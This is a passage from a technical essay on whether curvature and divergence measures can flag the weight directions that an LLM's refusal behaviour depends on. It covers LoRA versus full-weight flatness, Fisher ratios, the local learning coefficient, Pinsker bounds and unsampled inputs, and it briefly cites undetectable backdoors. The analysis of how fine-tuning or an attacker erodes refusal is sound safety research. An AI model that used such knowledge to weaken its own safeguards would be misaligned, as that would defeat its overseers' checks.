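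Rescaling is less of a problem when comparing the same matrix before and after training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports an 11.2-fold rise for the final down projection. For rescaling alone to cause this, the matrix's inputs would have had to grow about 3.3 times and its weights shrink by the same factor. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples is unlikely to change the weights that much.

Normalization layers add another symmetry. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that produce those inputs by $\alpha$ has no effect on the output. If $L(\alpha w)=L(w)$, differentiating twice gives

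$$H(\alpha w)=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}H(w).$$

Halving the weights makes every nonzero curvature four times as large. Enlarging them can make the network arbitrarily flat, because no other weights have to shrink to compensate, as they do when $u$ and $v$ are rescaled. Dinh and colleagues find the same for weight normalization, which represents a weight vector by its length and a separate direction. Shrinking the weights to about an eighth of their size would therefore be enough to produce the sixtyfold rise in curvature that Granziol found in a network with such layers.

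Da Silva and colleagues suspected that symmetries of attention explain why earlier studies found little relation between sharpness and generalization in transformers. Correcting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation, but its sign depended on the task. Sharper models generalized better within a set of image classifiers and worse within a set of language models.

### Flat in LoRA, sharp in the full weights

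LoRA has the same kind of symmetry as attention. It adds a product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Replacing $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ and $A$ with $MA$, for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, leaves the product unchanged. Multiplying $B$ by 100 and dividing $A$ by 100 raises the curvature along $A$ by a factor of 10,000, so a direction can look very stiff in LoRA coordinates without any change in the full weights.

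The reverse mistake is more serious. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Flat-LoRA*, work out which changes to the full weights a small change to the two factors can produce:

$$(B+E_B)(A+E_A)-BA=B\,E_A+E_B\,A+E_B\,E_A .$$

LoRA training normally starts with $B=0, so at first a small change to $A$ alone has no effect. $B$ also tends to stay small, so the change in the weights is mainly $E_BA$, where $E_B$ is the change to $B$. Each row of $E_BA$ is a combination of the $r$ rows of $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=8$, these changes span at most 32,768 of about 16.8 million dimensions, or 0.2%. Curvature in the other directions has almost no effect on the curvature measured in $A$ and $B$.

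The two-parameter example shows that a direction can be stiff in the full weights but look flat in LoRA coordinates. If we treat $(a,b)$ as a weight matrix with one row, the LoRA update is $BA$, where $B$ is a single number and $A=(A_1,A_2)$. At the start, $B=0$ and $A=(1,0)$. The change in $b$ is $BA_2$, so the loss on harmful requests is $50(BA_2)^2$. All its second derivatives are zero at this point, so refusal looks flat in all three LoRA coordinates, even though the same loss has a curvature of 100 along $b$ in the full weights.

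Flatness in LoRA coordinates doesn't imply flatness in the full weights. This matters less if all further changes go through the same small factors, because the directions those factors don't cover may be hard to reach. But developers usually merge $BA$ into $W$ before using the model, and rounding the merged weights or fine-tuning all of them can move the model along those directions.

Li and colleagues plotted the loss of an image classifier along random directions in the full weight space and found that ordinary LoRA had ended in a sharp region, which was sharper at rank 1 than at rank 16. They also fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, with methods that seek flatness either in the LoRA factors or in the full weights. SAM trains against the small weight change that raises the loss most, while their own method uses random noise. The table gives accuracy on CoLA, which tests whether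 sentences are grammatical, and MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Method | Where it seeks flatness | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | nowhere | 82.87% | 88.56% |
| SAM | LoRA factors | 83.31% | 88.98% |
| SAM | full weights | 83.67% | 89.26% |
| Random noise | LoRA factors | 83.19% | 88.81% |
| Random noise | full weights | 83.61% | 89.59% |

Seeking flatness in the full weights gave higher accuracy than seeking it in the factors in all four comparisons, but by less than one percentage point, and the standard deviations over three runs were between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The best size of weight change for SAM was 0.05 in the full weights and 0.003 in the factors, since a distance in one set of coordinates has no fixed meaning in the other. The algebra is stronger evidence than these accuracies that the two kinds of flatness can differ.

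None of these experiments tested refusal. A developer who finds low safety curvature in the LoRA factors still doesn't know whether refusal will survive changes to the merged weights. Computing the curvature in the full weights avoids the ambiguity between $A$ and $B$, but it doesn't guarantee a useful warning. For example, the overlap score in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* failed under LoRA even though it uses the full weight change.

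## Measures that do not depend on the parameterization, and the choices they still make

The eigenvalues of the Hessian depend on the coordinates because the coordinates set the unit of length. We can remove this dependence by choosing a rule for measuring length, called a metric, and converting it whenever we reparameterize the weights. A metric assigns a positive definite matrix $G$ to each setting of the weights, so that a small step $d$ has squared length $d^\top G\,d$. For Euclidean length, $G$ is the identity matrix.

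Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that sharpness looks inconsistent because people leave the metric out of the formula and then forget to convert it. At a minimum, $G$ and the Hessian follow the same rule under a change of coordinates, $G_\eta=S^\top GS$ and $H_\eta=S^\top HS$, so

$$G_\eta^{-1}H_\eta=S^{-1}\,(G^{-1}H)\,S .$$

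Two matrices related in this way have the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same trace and determinant. The eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ solve $Hv=\lambda Gv$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along $v$ divided by the squared length of $v$ under the metric.

In the two-parameter example, let the metric be Euclidean in $a$ and $b$. If we write $b=100c$, one unit of $c$ is 100 units of $b$, so the entry of $G$ for $c$ is $100^2=10{,}000$. The curvature of the average loss along $c$ is 10. Dividing it by the entry of $G$ gives $10/10{,}000=0.001$, the same value as for $b$.

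Away from a minimum, the Hessian also needs a correction that depends on the slope and on how the metric varies from point to point. The loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ at $w=0.25$ had a curvature of 1 in $w$ but $-0.125$ in $\log w$. If length is Euclidean in $w$, the metric in $\log w$ is $w^2=0.0625$. In this case, the correction subtracts the slope in $\log w$ from the curvature, which gives $-0.125-(-0.1875)=0.0625$. Dividing this by the metric gives 1, the same as the curvature in $w$.

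Someone still has to choose the metric $G$. Any positive definite matrix qualifies, and Kristiadi and colleagues don't recommend a particular one. An engineer who uses Euclidean length in $c$ instead of $b$ will find a curvature of 10 in every coordinate system and call the direction stiff. Invariance means only that people who use the same metric will find the same curvature, whichever coordinates they work in.

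Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, build this choice into the definition. They call a model sloppy when the distance between its predictions differs greatly from a chosen reference distance between its parameters. The usual test, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, takes Euclidean distance as the reference. One of their examples is a straight line observed at times 0 and 1. With the intercept and slope as parameters, the Fisher matrix is

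$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the ratio is about 6.9. If we describe the same line by its heights at the two times, the Fisher matrix is the identity and the ratio is 1.

### Measures that remove the scale of the weights

A constant metric doesn't remove the differences caused by rescaling symmetries, because a rescaling changes the weights themselves instead of renaming them. In the network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, the Euclidean metric still gives a largest eigenvalue of 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries aside. The metric has to vary with the weights to give the same eigenvalues at both points. If $G$ is diagonal with entries $1/u^2$ and $1/v^2$, so that length measures relative change, the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ are 2 and 0 wherever $uv=1$.

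Adaptive sharpness uses this idea. It is the largest rise in loss when each weight may change only in proportion to its size:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta/|w|\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

Each weight's change is divided by that weight's magnitude, and $\rho$ limits the resulting relative change. A second version averages over random changes instead of taking the worst one. For small $\rho$, it equals $\tfrac12\rho^2\sum_iw_i^2H_{ii}$. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that both versions stay the same when individual weights are multiplied by any factors that preserve the network's function. This covers rescaling between layers and between the queries and keys of an attention layer.

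However, a relative change depends on where zero is. In the two-parameter example, both weights are zero after training, so adaptive sharpness allows no change to them and its value is zero even on harmful requests. If the computer stored $b+1$ instead of $b$, the model would be the same, but the stored weight would be 1 and the average version of adaptive sharpness would be $50\rho^2$ on those requests.

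Adaptive sharpness also falls when the network's outputs grow, because cross-entropy saturates. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore test a second form that divides the logits by their standard deviation. This makes models that differ in confidence more comparable, but it would hide the size of the margin in a two-logit choice between refusing and complying. The two normalized logits always differ by 2, whether the original margin is 10 or 0.1, so the loss doesn't change until the model's choice flips.

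Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, work with one layer at a time. Let $w_s$ be row $s$ of the layer's weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ the block of the Hessian for rows $s$ and $s'$. Relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Rescaling whole layers leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Rescaling a single neuron does too, unless that neuron feeds the layer for which $\kappa$ is computed. For example, if a row has weights $(1,1)$ and each weight has a curvature of 1, then the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the curvatures is $\kappa=(1+1)(1+1)=4$. If the first input becomes ten times as large and its weight a tenth as large, the curvatures become 100 and 1, and $\kappa=1.01\times101\approx102$. Dividing each input by its spread over the sample removes this exception.

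*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the squared length of a layer's weights by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the layer's Hessian. The resulting measure is invariant only to rescaling whole layers. The paper also gives a measure for single neurons, $w_j^\top H_jw_j$, that is invariant to every rescaling of individual weights that preserves the network's function.

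Another approach is to search all the rescaled copies of a network for the flattest. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, define their measure as the smallest Hessian trace that one can reach by multiplying the layers by positive factors whose product is 1. For a network with $D$ layers and no bias terms, the answer is

$$D\,\Big(\prod_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{tr}(H_d)\Big)^{1/D},$$

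where $H_d$ is the Hessian within layer $d$. For the network with $u$ and $v$, this is $2\sqrt{v^2u^2}=2$ at every minimum. Rescaling single neurons can still change it. Suppose two layers meet at two neurons and each neuron contributes 1 to the trace of each layer, so that the measure is 4. Making one neuron's incoming weights ten times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth gives traces of 1.01 and 101, and the measure rises to about 20.

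One can also describe a model by the set of all predictions it can make, instead of by its weights. Transtrum and colleagues use the widths of this set, which in sloppy models is long in a few directions and thin in the rest. For example, if a signal is the sum of two decaying exponentials that each start at 1, the total at time 1 can be anything from 0 to 2. If that total is 1, the total at time 2 must lie between 0.5 and 1. These limits are the same whether the parameters are decay rates, their logarithms or half-lives.

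| Measure | What it multiplies or compares | Leaves it unchanged | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | curvature and squared size, weight by weight | rescaling individual weights, if the function stays the same | adding a constant to a weight; mixing weights, as in attention |
| Relative flatness | products of rows and traces of Hessian blocks | rescaling layers, and most neurons | rescaling a neuron that feeds the layer |
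| Minimum sharpness | Hessian traces of all the layers | rescaling whole layers | rescaling single neurons |
| Width of the prediction set | largest and smallest possible predictions | any renaming of the parameters | other inputs, or another scale for the outputs |

The widths are invariant to the most changes, but they give the least information about a particular trained network. A model that can refuse with any probability from 0 to 1 has a width of 1 on that prediction, however close its current weights are to failing. Large networks can fit even random labels, so most widths would be near their maximum unless we counted only the predictions that training can reach. The widths also depend on how we weight the inputs. If we scale each prediction by the square root of its input's frequency, as an average squared error does, the width for harmful requests shrinks from 1 to about 0.003.

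### How well invariant measures track generalization

Researchers proposed most of these measures to predict how well a network generalizes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness does so on several collections of trained models, mainly transformers.

The first collection held 56 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but sharpness with normalized logits didn't separate the better models from the worse ones. Without normalization, flatter models tended to have higher errors. Among 72 models based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, flatter models consistently did worse on altered kinds of image such as sketches. For 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above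 0.04, although their errors on one test set ranged from about 45% to 95%.

The learning rate explains part of this. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter networks. These rates can help when a network is trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage useful features from pretraining. Sharpness therefore tracks the learning rate in both settings, but its relation to error differs between them.

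The researchers also trained 200 small convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the rank correlation was 0.30 for one form of the measure and $-0.36$ for the other. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within such groups.

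Earlier results were more favorable. Petzka and colleagues compared 110 trained copies of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and found that relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap better than the Hessian trace and three other measures. One of those three, the Fisher–Rao norm, is also invariant to rescaling but had the weakest correlation of all, so invariance alone doesn't make a measure predictive. Ibayashi and colleagues found that minimum sharpness rose with the generalization gap as they randomized more of the labels of handwritten digits. This test is easier because changing the labels changes the loss itself, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded such comparisons.

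The theory behind relative flatness also assumes that, for the data in question, small changes to a network's internal features don't change the correct label. In synthetic data that violated this assumption, Petzka and colleagues found no correlation between flatness and generalization.

A simple model shows why no invariant measure can be best for all data. Let a linear predictor have coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute value. Neither depends on how $\beta_i$ splits into $u_i$ and $v_i$. A predictor with coefficients $(3,0,0)$ has lower average sharpness than one with $(1.5,1.5,1.5)$, 3 against 4.5, but higher worst-case sharpness, 3 against 1.5. The average measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure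 is better when many inputs matter about equally.

In 2025, da Silva and colleagues corrected for the larger symmetries of attention, but that didn't settle the question either, because the correlation still changed sign between tasks. All these experiments concern average accuracy on new data. They don't test whether an invariant measure could locate the weights behind refusal, which would require a metric connected to refusal or to ordinary performance.

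### Comparing two Fisher matrices

One such metric is the Fisher matrix of ordinary use. Let $F_{\text{safety}}$ be the Fisher matrix on harmful requests and $F_{\text{general}}$ the one on the whole mix of inputs. The directions to look for solve

$$F_{\text{safety}}\,v=\lambda\,F_{\text{general}}\,v .$$

Each $\lambda$ is the ratio of the safety curvature to the general curvature along $v$. A change of coordinates transforms both matrices in the same way, so the ratio stays the same. Chvykov and Hoel (2020) point this out in *Causal Geometry* for any two Fisher metrics on the same parameters.

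In the two-parameter example, $\lambda$ is zero for $a$ and $100/0.001=100{,}000$ for $b$. If we use $c$ instead of $b$, both curvatures grow by a factor of 10,000, so $\lambda$ is still 100,000. To second order, a weight change that raises the average loss by $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss on harmful requests by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\lambda$. For $\varepsilon=0.00002$ this limit is 2 nats, which is the increase produced by the earlier step of 0.2 in $b$.

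The comparison also works well when there is partial overlap. When refusal depended on $0.6a+0.8b$, the stiffest direction of the safety loss was that mixture. But the comparison returned $b$ alone, again with $\lambda=100{,}000$, because changing $b$ damages refusal with the smallest increase in the average loss.

But $\lambda$ measures how exclusively a direction affects the model's outputs on harmful requests, so a large value doesn't mean that refusal is easy to break. The general Fisher contains the safety Fisher with weight $p$, so by the mixture rule $\lambda$ cannot exceed $1/p$, which is 100,000 here. Any direction that affects outputs only on harmful requests reaches this limit. If the safety curvature along $b$ were 0.0001 instead of 100, $\lambda$ would be the same, but a step of 0.2 would raise the loss by only 0.000002 nats. To learn how far the weights can move before refusal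 fails, we need the safety curvature itself and a stated step size.

For the same reason, saturation cancels out when only harmful requests use a direction, since it lowers both curvatures by the same factor. This no longer holds if common inputs also use the direction. Suppose they contribute a curvature of 0.01 along $b$. Then $\lambda$ is about 9,100 when the safety curvature is 100, but only 11 when it is 0.11, the value we found for a confident refusal.

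### When the general Fisher has no inverse

Computing $\lambda$ requires dividing by the general curvature, which can be zero. If we estimate $F_{\text{general}}$ from ordinary text that contains no harmful requests, $b$ has no general curvature and its $\lambda$ is infinite. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network is singular (it has no inverse), so it isn't a valid metric.

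Sampling alone is enough to cause this in a large model. A Fisher matrix averaged from one gradient per token has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are tokens. The 20 million tokens that Merullo and colleagues used could therefore cover at most 0.3% of the directions in a model with seven billion weights.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple $\delta$ of the identity matrix to $F_{\text{general}}$. But this uses Euclidean length in the chosen coordinates, so the result again depends on the parameterization. The effect is large even in the two-parameter example, where $F_{\text{general}}$ has an inverse.

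| Damping $\delta$ | $\lambda$ with $b$ as the parameter | $\lambda$ with $c$ as the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 99,990 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 99,010 |
| 10 | 10 | 50,000 |

If we leave harmful requests out of the general data, only the damping $\delta$ remains in the denominator. Then $\lambda$ is $100/\delta$ for $b$ and $1{,}000{,}000/\delta$ for $c$, so the choice of units changes $\lambda$ by a factor of 10,000 for any $\delta$.

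Converting the damping matrix too would restore agreement. Kristiadi and colleagues' framework allows this because it accepts any positive definite matrix, damped or not. Someone must still choose the coordinates in which the damping is a multiple of the identity, and this choice matters most in the directions that ordinary data do not constrain.

Mathematicians sometimes use a pseudoinverse instead, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. This would be worse for finding fragile directions. If ordinary text doesn't use $b$ at all, the pseudoinverse is zero along $b$. Multiplying it by the safety Fisher then gives $b$ a score of zero, so the direction that refusal depends on would look like the least important one.

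### Letting the disturbance set the metric

A metric determines which weight changes count as equally large. If we know what is going to disturb the weights, the disturbance can answer that question for us. Suppose it is random, with an average of zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. To second order, the average rise in loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H),$$

which is half the trace of $G^{-1}H$ for the metric $G=\Sigma^{-1}$. Changes that the disturbance often makes are short under this metric, and changes that it rarely makes are long.

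Chvykov and Hoel develop a similar idea for scientific models. They measure the distance between parameter values in two ways, by how much the observed effects differ and by how precisely an experimenter can set the parameters. In their example, an experimenter treats two species of bacteria with two antibiotics but can count only the total population, which is a sum of two decaying exponentials. When each antibiotic acts mainly on one species, the most informative description is a single population at early times and two separate species at intermediate times. When both antibiotics affect both species, the two-species description is never the most informative. They point out that the usual analysis of sloppiness tacitly assumes one can set every parameter with the same precision.

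For a language model, the disturbance might be rounding, further training or noise in the hardware. Suppose the best value of $b$ in the stored weights is 0.02, and the loss on harmful requests has a curvature of 100 at that value.

| Disturbance | Change in $b$ | Rise in loss on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| rounding with a relative error of up to 0.4% | up to 0.00008 | up to 0.0000003 |
| rounding to multiples of 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
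| random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | typically 0.01 | 0.005 on average |
| 100 Adam steps of 0.001, all in one direction | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The curvature is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the disturbance. Floating-point formats space their values roughly in proportion to the size of the weight, so relative change is the natural measure, which supports using adaptive sharpness. A fixed grid produces errors of similar size in large and small weights, so Euclidean length suits it better, with a separate scale for each group of weights that shares a grid. Euclidean length also suits noise of equal strength in every weight.

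Under Adam, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient. If fine-tuning has a steady gradient of 1 along $a$ and 0.01 along $b$, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 needs 20,000 steps to move $b$ by 0.2. Adam with the same learning rate needs about 200. Adam's metric depends on the sizes of the gradients, which makes it equally easy to move along either direction.

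However, Adam's metric doesn't convert correctly when someone changes the coordinates and runs Adam again. Adam moves $c$ by 0.001 per step, just as it moved $b$, but this moves the model 100 times as far. The right metric is therefore the one for the coordinates used in training, because they are part of the training procedure even though they are arbitrary as a description of the model.

The same metric determines whether training is stable. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ is unstable if an eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ exceeds $2/\alpha$. If the optimizer first multiplies the gradient by $G^{-1}$, the limit applies to the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ instead. For example, a step size of 0.01 gives a limit of 200. A curvature of 10,000 is far above that, but training is stable if the optimizer divides the gradient in that direction by 10,000. Momentum changes the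 limit, but it still applies to the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$. The largest of these is called the preconditioned sharpness. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues showed that it evolves during adaptive training much as ordinary sharpness does during gradient descent, where the largest eigenvalue of $H$ settles at a level inversely proportional to the learning rate.

Kristiadi and colleagues also report that Adam finds much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent when the calculation includes the metric. If each optimizer has its own metric, however, the two sharpness values are based on different units of length. Neither value depends on the coordinates, but the difference between them depends on the metrics as well as the minima.

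Covariance describes a disturbance with no preferred direction. Fine-tuning usually has a preferred direction, and an attacker chooses one, so $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)$ can greatly underestimate the loss increase in both cases. The largest eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ determines the worst-case increase for a step of a given length, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

### The local learning coefficient

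All the curvature measures above describe a loss by a quadratic. The local learning coefficient instead measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the tolerance for loss shrinks. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Fisher matrix has no inverse. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. For small $\varepsilon$, apart from possible logarithmic factors,

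$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (It is unrelated to the eigenvalues that share its symbol.)

In the two-parameter example, the low-loss region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the coefficient is 1. In general, each direction with positive curvature contributes $\tfrac12$ at an ordinary quadratic minimum, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. A loss of $b^4$ also has zero curvature at its minimum, but it contributes $\tfrac14$, so the coefficient can distinguish it from a flat direction when the Hessian can't.

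A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near the minimum by a factor that stays between two positive limits, so it can change $C$ but not the exponent. Rescaling symmetries don't change the exponent either. The network with $u$ and $v$ has an exponent of $\tfrac12$ at every minimum, whether its largest eigenvalue is 2 or 100.01.

The drawback of this invariance is that the coefficient does not measure the size of a nonzero curvature. The average loss has a coefficient of 1 whether the curvature along $b$ is 0.001 or 1,000. The coefficient is also a single number, so it does not identify which direction matters.

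Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones, $w^*$. A common estimator is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and the sampling density is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$. The term with $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to the trained weights, and it measures closeness in Euclidean length. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$ along an axis, that axis contributes

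$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. A direction counts fully only if its curvature is large compared with $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so the estimate depends on the units. With a million data points, the two-parameter example gives the following values.

| Setting of $\gamma$ | Estimate with $b$ as the parameter | Estimate with $c$ as the parameter | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
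| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1 |

These are exact averages, but in practice the sampler's step size, batch size and running time add further errors. The theory also requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, which a trained language model may not have reached. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, the estimate can be negative.

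The coefficient also depends on the data. On common inputs alone it is $\tfrac12$, because the loss is flat along $b$. Adding harmful requests, however rare, raises it to 1, because any positive curvature along $b$ is enough. But most random samples of 10,000 inputs contain no harmful request, and on those samples the coefficient is $\tfrac12$ in every coordinate system.

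## Whether a loss-based measure can reliably flag critical directions

A loss-based measure can be the same in every coordinate system and still misidentify the directions that matter for refusal. If an engineer uses it to decide which directions compression or fine-tuning should leave alone, it can miss a critical direction, so that these changes could damage refusal. It can also flag a harmless direction, which rules out changes that would have done no damage.

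To count these errors, we need a definition of "critical" that doesn't depend on the loss. We call a direction critical if a step of length 0.2 along it changes the average probability of refusing a harmful request by more than 0.1. In the two-parameter example, $b$ is critical and $a$ is not. A different step length or threshold could change which directions count as critical.

A measure can avoid all misses by flagging every direction, or all false alarms by flagging none, but either choice maximizes the other error. When critical directions are scarce, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 weight components are critical, and a measure flags 9 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 109 components, of which only about 8% are critical.

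### What a small divergence guarantees

The best argument for trusting a loss-based measure comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If $Q$ is the distribution of a model's responses to a request before a weight change and $P$ is the distribution afterwards, then

$$|P(\text{refuse})-Q(\text{refuse})|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)} .$$

To keep the change in refusal probability to at most 0.1, it is enough for the KL divergence to be at most $2\times0.1^2=0.02$ nats.

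The same limit applies to averages over many harmful requests, because the average of the square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. But it limits only the change in the average refusal rate. If 1% of the requests account for all the divergence, each of them can have a divergence of 2 nats, and their refusal probability can change by as much as 1 without violating the inequality.

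As with the loss on a rare group, the divergence on harmful requests is at most the overall average divided by their share $p$, because KL divergence is never negative. With $p=0.00001$, the average must therefore be at most

$$0.00001\times0.02=0.0000002\text{ nats}.$$

An average measure can give a valid guarantee about a rare behavior. The guarantee holds for any architecture and any size of weight change, and it doesn't depend on the coordinates, because KL divergence compares outputs. It also covers behaviors nobody has thought to test, as long as at least a share $p$ of inputs trigger them.

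Such a measure is hard to use because it requires great precision. The edit by Merullo and colleagues raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats per token, which is 900,000 times the limit, though a rise in loss isn't quite the same as a KL divergence, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The limit also applies to whole responses, whose divergence is the sum over their tokens, so for responses of 300 tokens it is less than a billionth of a nat per token. The limit is on the true average over all inputs, and a sample of 10,000 inputs probably contains no harmful request, so measuring zero divergence on it would guarantee nothing about refusal.

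Measuring the divergence on harmful requests directly is much easier, since the limit there is 0.02 nats by Pinsker's inequality. The limit can be looser if we know how confident the model is. For a model that refuses 99.995% of the time, any change that lowers this probability by 0.1 produces a divergence of at least 0.67 nats, about 34 times the Pinsker limit.

Curvature is a less reliable basis for the guarantee. To second order, a step of 0.2 along a direction with Fisher curvature $\kappa$ produces a divergence of $0.02\kappa$. The limit therefore corresponds to a curvature of 1 on harmful requests, or 0.00001 averaged over the whole mix of inputs. Flagging every direction with an average curvature above 0.00001 will catch $b$, which has 0.001, but it will also flag $a$ and probably most of the directions that ordinary text uses at all.

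The quadratic estimate can also be too low, so that a critical direction is missed. In the saturation example, the curvature along $b$ was only 0.11, so a cutoff of 1 would miss it, although the exact divergence for a step of 0.2 is 4.3 nats. Pinsker's inequality applies only to the exact divergence, so it gives no guarantee when just the quadratic estimate is small.

Even an exact KL divergence can cause false alarms, because it responds to every change in the output distribution. Suppose a model refuses with "I can't help" half the time and "I won't help" the other half, and a weight change makes it always say "I can't help". The divergence is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, far above the limit, though the model refuses as often as before. To avoid this, we would have to classify responses as refusals or compliance before comparing the distributions, which means measuring the behavior directly.

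### Inputs that the sample never reaches

So far we have assumed that the sample includes the inputs that matter. If it doesn't, a direction can control a behavior without affecting the measured loss at all. Take a model $f_0$ whose input is a single number $x$, and add one ReLU:

$$f_w(x)=f_0(x)+w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c).$$

If every sampled input is below $c$, the added term is zero on the whole sample for any $w$. The loss on the sample therefore doesn't depend on $w$, and its derivatives with respect to $w$ are zero at every order. But $w$ can still determine whether the model refuses or complies above $c$. Suppose the output is the margin between refusing and complying, and $f_0$ is 10 everywhere. At $x=c+2$ the margin is $10+2w$. With $w=0$ the model almost always refuses, with $w=-5$ it refuses half the time, and with $w=-10$ it almost always complies.

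No Hessian, Fisher matrix or learning coefficient computed on this sample can detect the effect of $w$. Neither can moving $w$ a long way and measuring the loss again, or running a behavioral test on the same inputs.

We assume that no sampled input reaches $c$, that $w$ only scales this one unit, and that the loss has no penalty on the size of the weights. Such a penalty would give $w$ some curvature, but not because of its effect on behavior. We also assume that the engineer looks only at the loss. Someone who inspected the network would find a unit that never activates on the sample, but would still have to work out whether it matters.

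Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^{x-c})$, removes the exact zero, but the output's sensitivity to $w$ at $x=c-10$ is only about 0.000045. For squared error, the curvature is the square of that, about 0.000000002, compared with 4.5 at $x=c+2$. The curvature at $x=c-10$ is around two billion times smaller, so rounding errors could easily hide it. Smooth functions can also be exactly zero at any finite number of points. For example, the term $w(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$ is smooth and vanishes at all $n$ sampled inputs.

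It helps more if the same weight affects both rare and ordinary inputs. If $w$ multiplies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+x$, then changing it also alters the output on ordinary inputs, and therefore the loss. But if another weight $u$ multiplies $x$ alone, raising $w$ and lowering $u$ by the same amount changes the behavior above $c$ while leaving every sampled output unchanged. So sharing a weight makes changes to the rare behavior show up in the loss only if other weights can't cancel its effect on the sampled outputs.

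The pruning results of Chhabra and Khalili suggest that real models share features between refusal and ordinary use. The construction shows only that a sample alone can't rule out units like the one above, not that refusal depends on them. Any guarantee about unsampled inputs therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the sampled ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can also contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

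### Reducing a matrix to one number

Many studies summarize a Hessian by its trace, its largest eigenvalue or the volume of the region with low loss, and so discard other information in the matrix. In two dimensions, this volume is the area of the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. The area is $2\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{h_ah_b}$, where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the curvatures along the two axes.

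| Average loss in the two-parameter example | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Area of the low-loss region |
|---|---|---|---|
| original: 1 along $a$, 0.001 along $b$ | 1.001 | 1 | $199\varepsilon$ |
| the two curvatures swapped | 1.001 | 1 | $199\varepsilon$ |
| $b$ ten times as stiff | 1.01 | 1 | $63\varepsilon$ |
| $a$ ten times as stiff | 10.001 | 10 | $63\varepsilon$ |
| $b$ completely flat | 1 | 1 | infinite |

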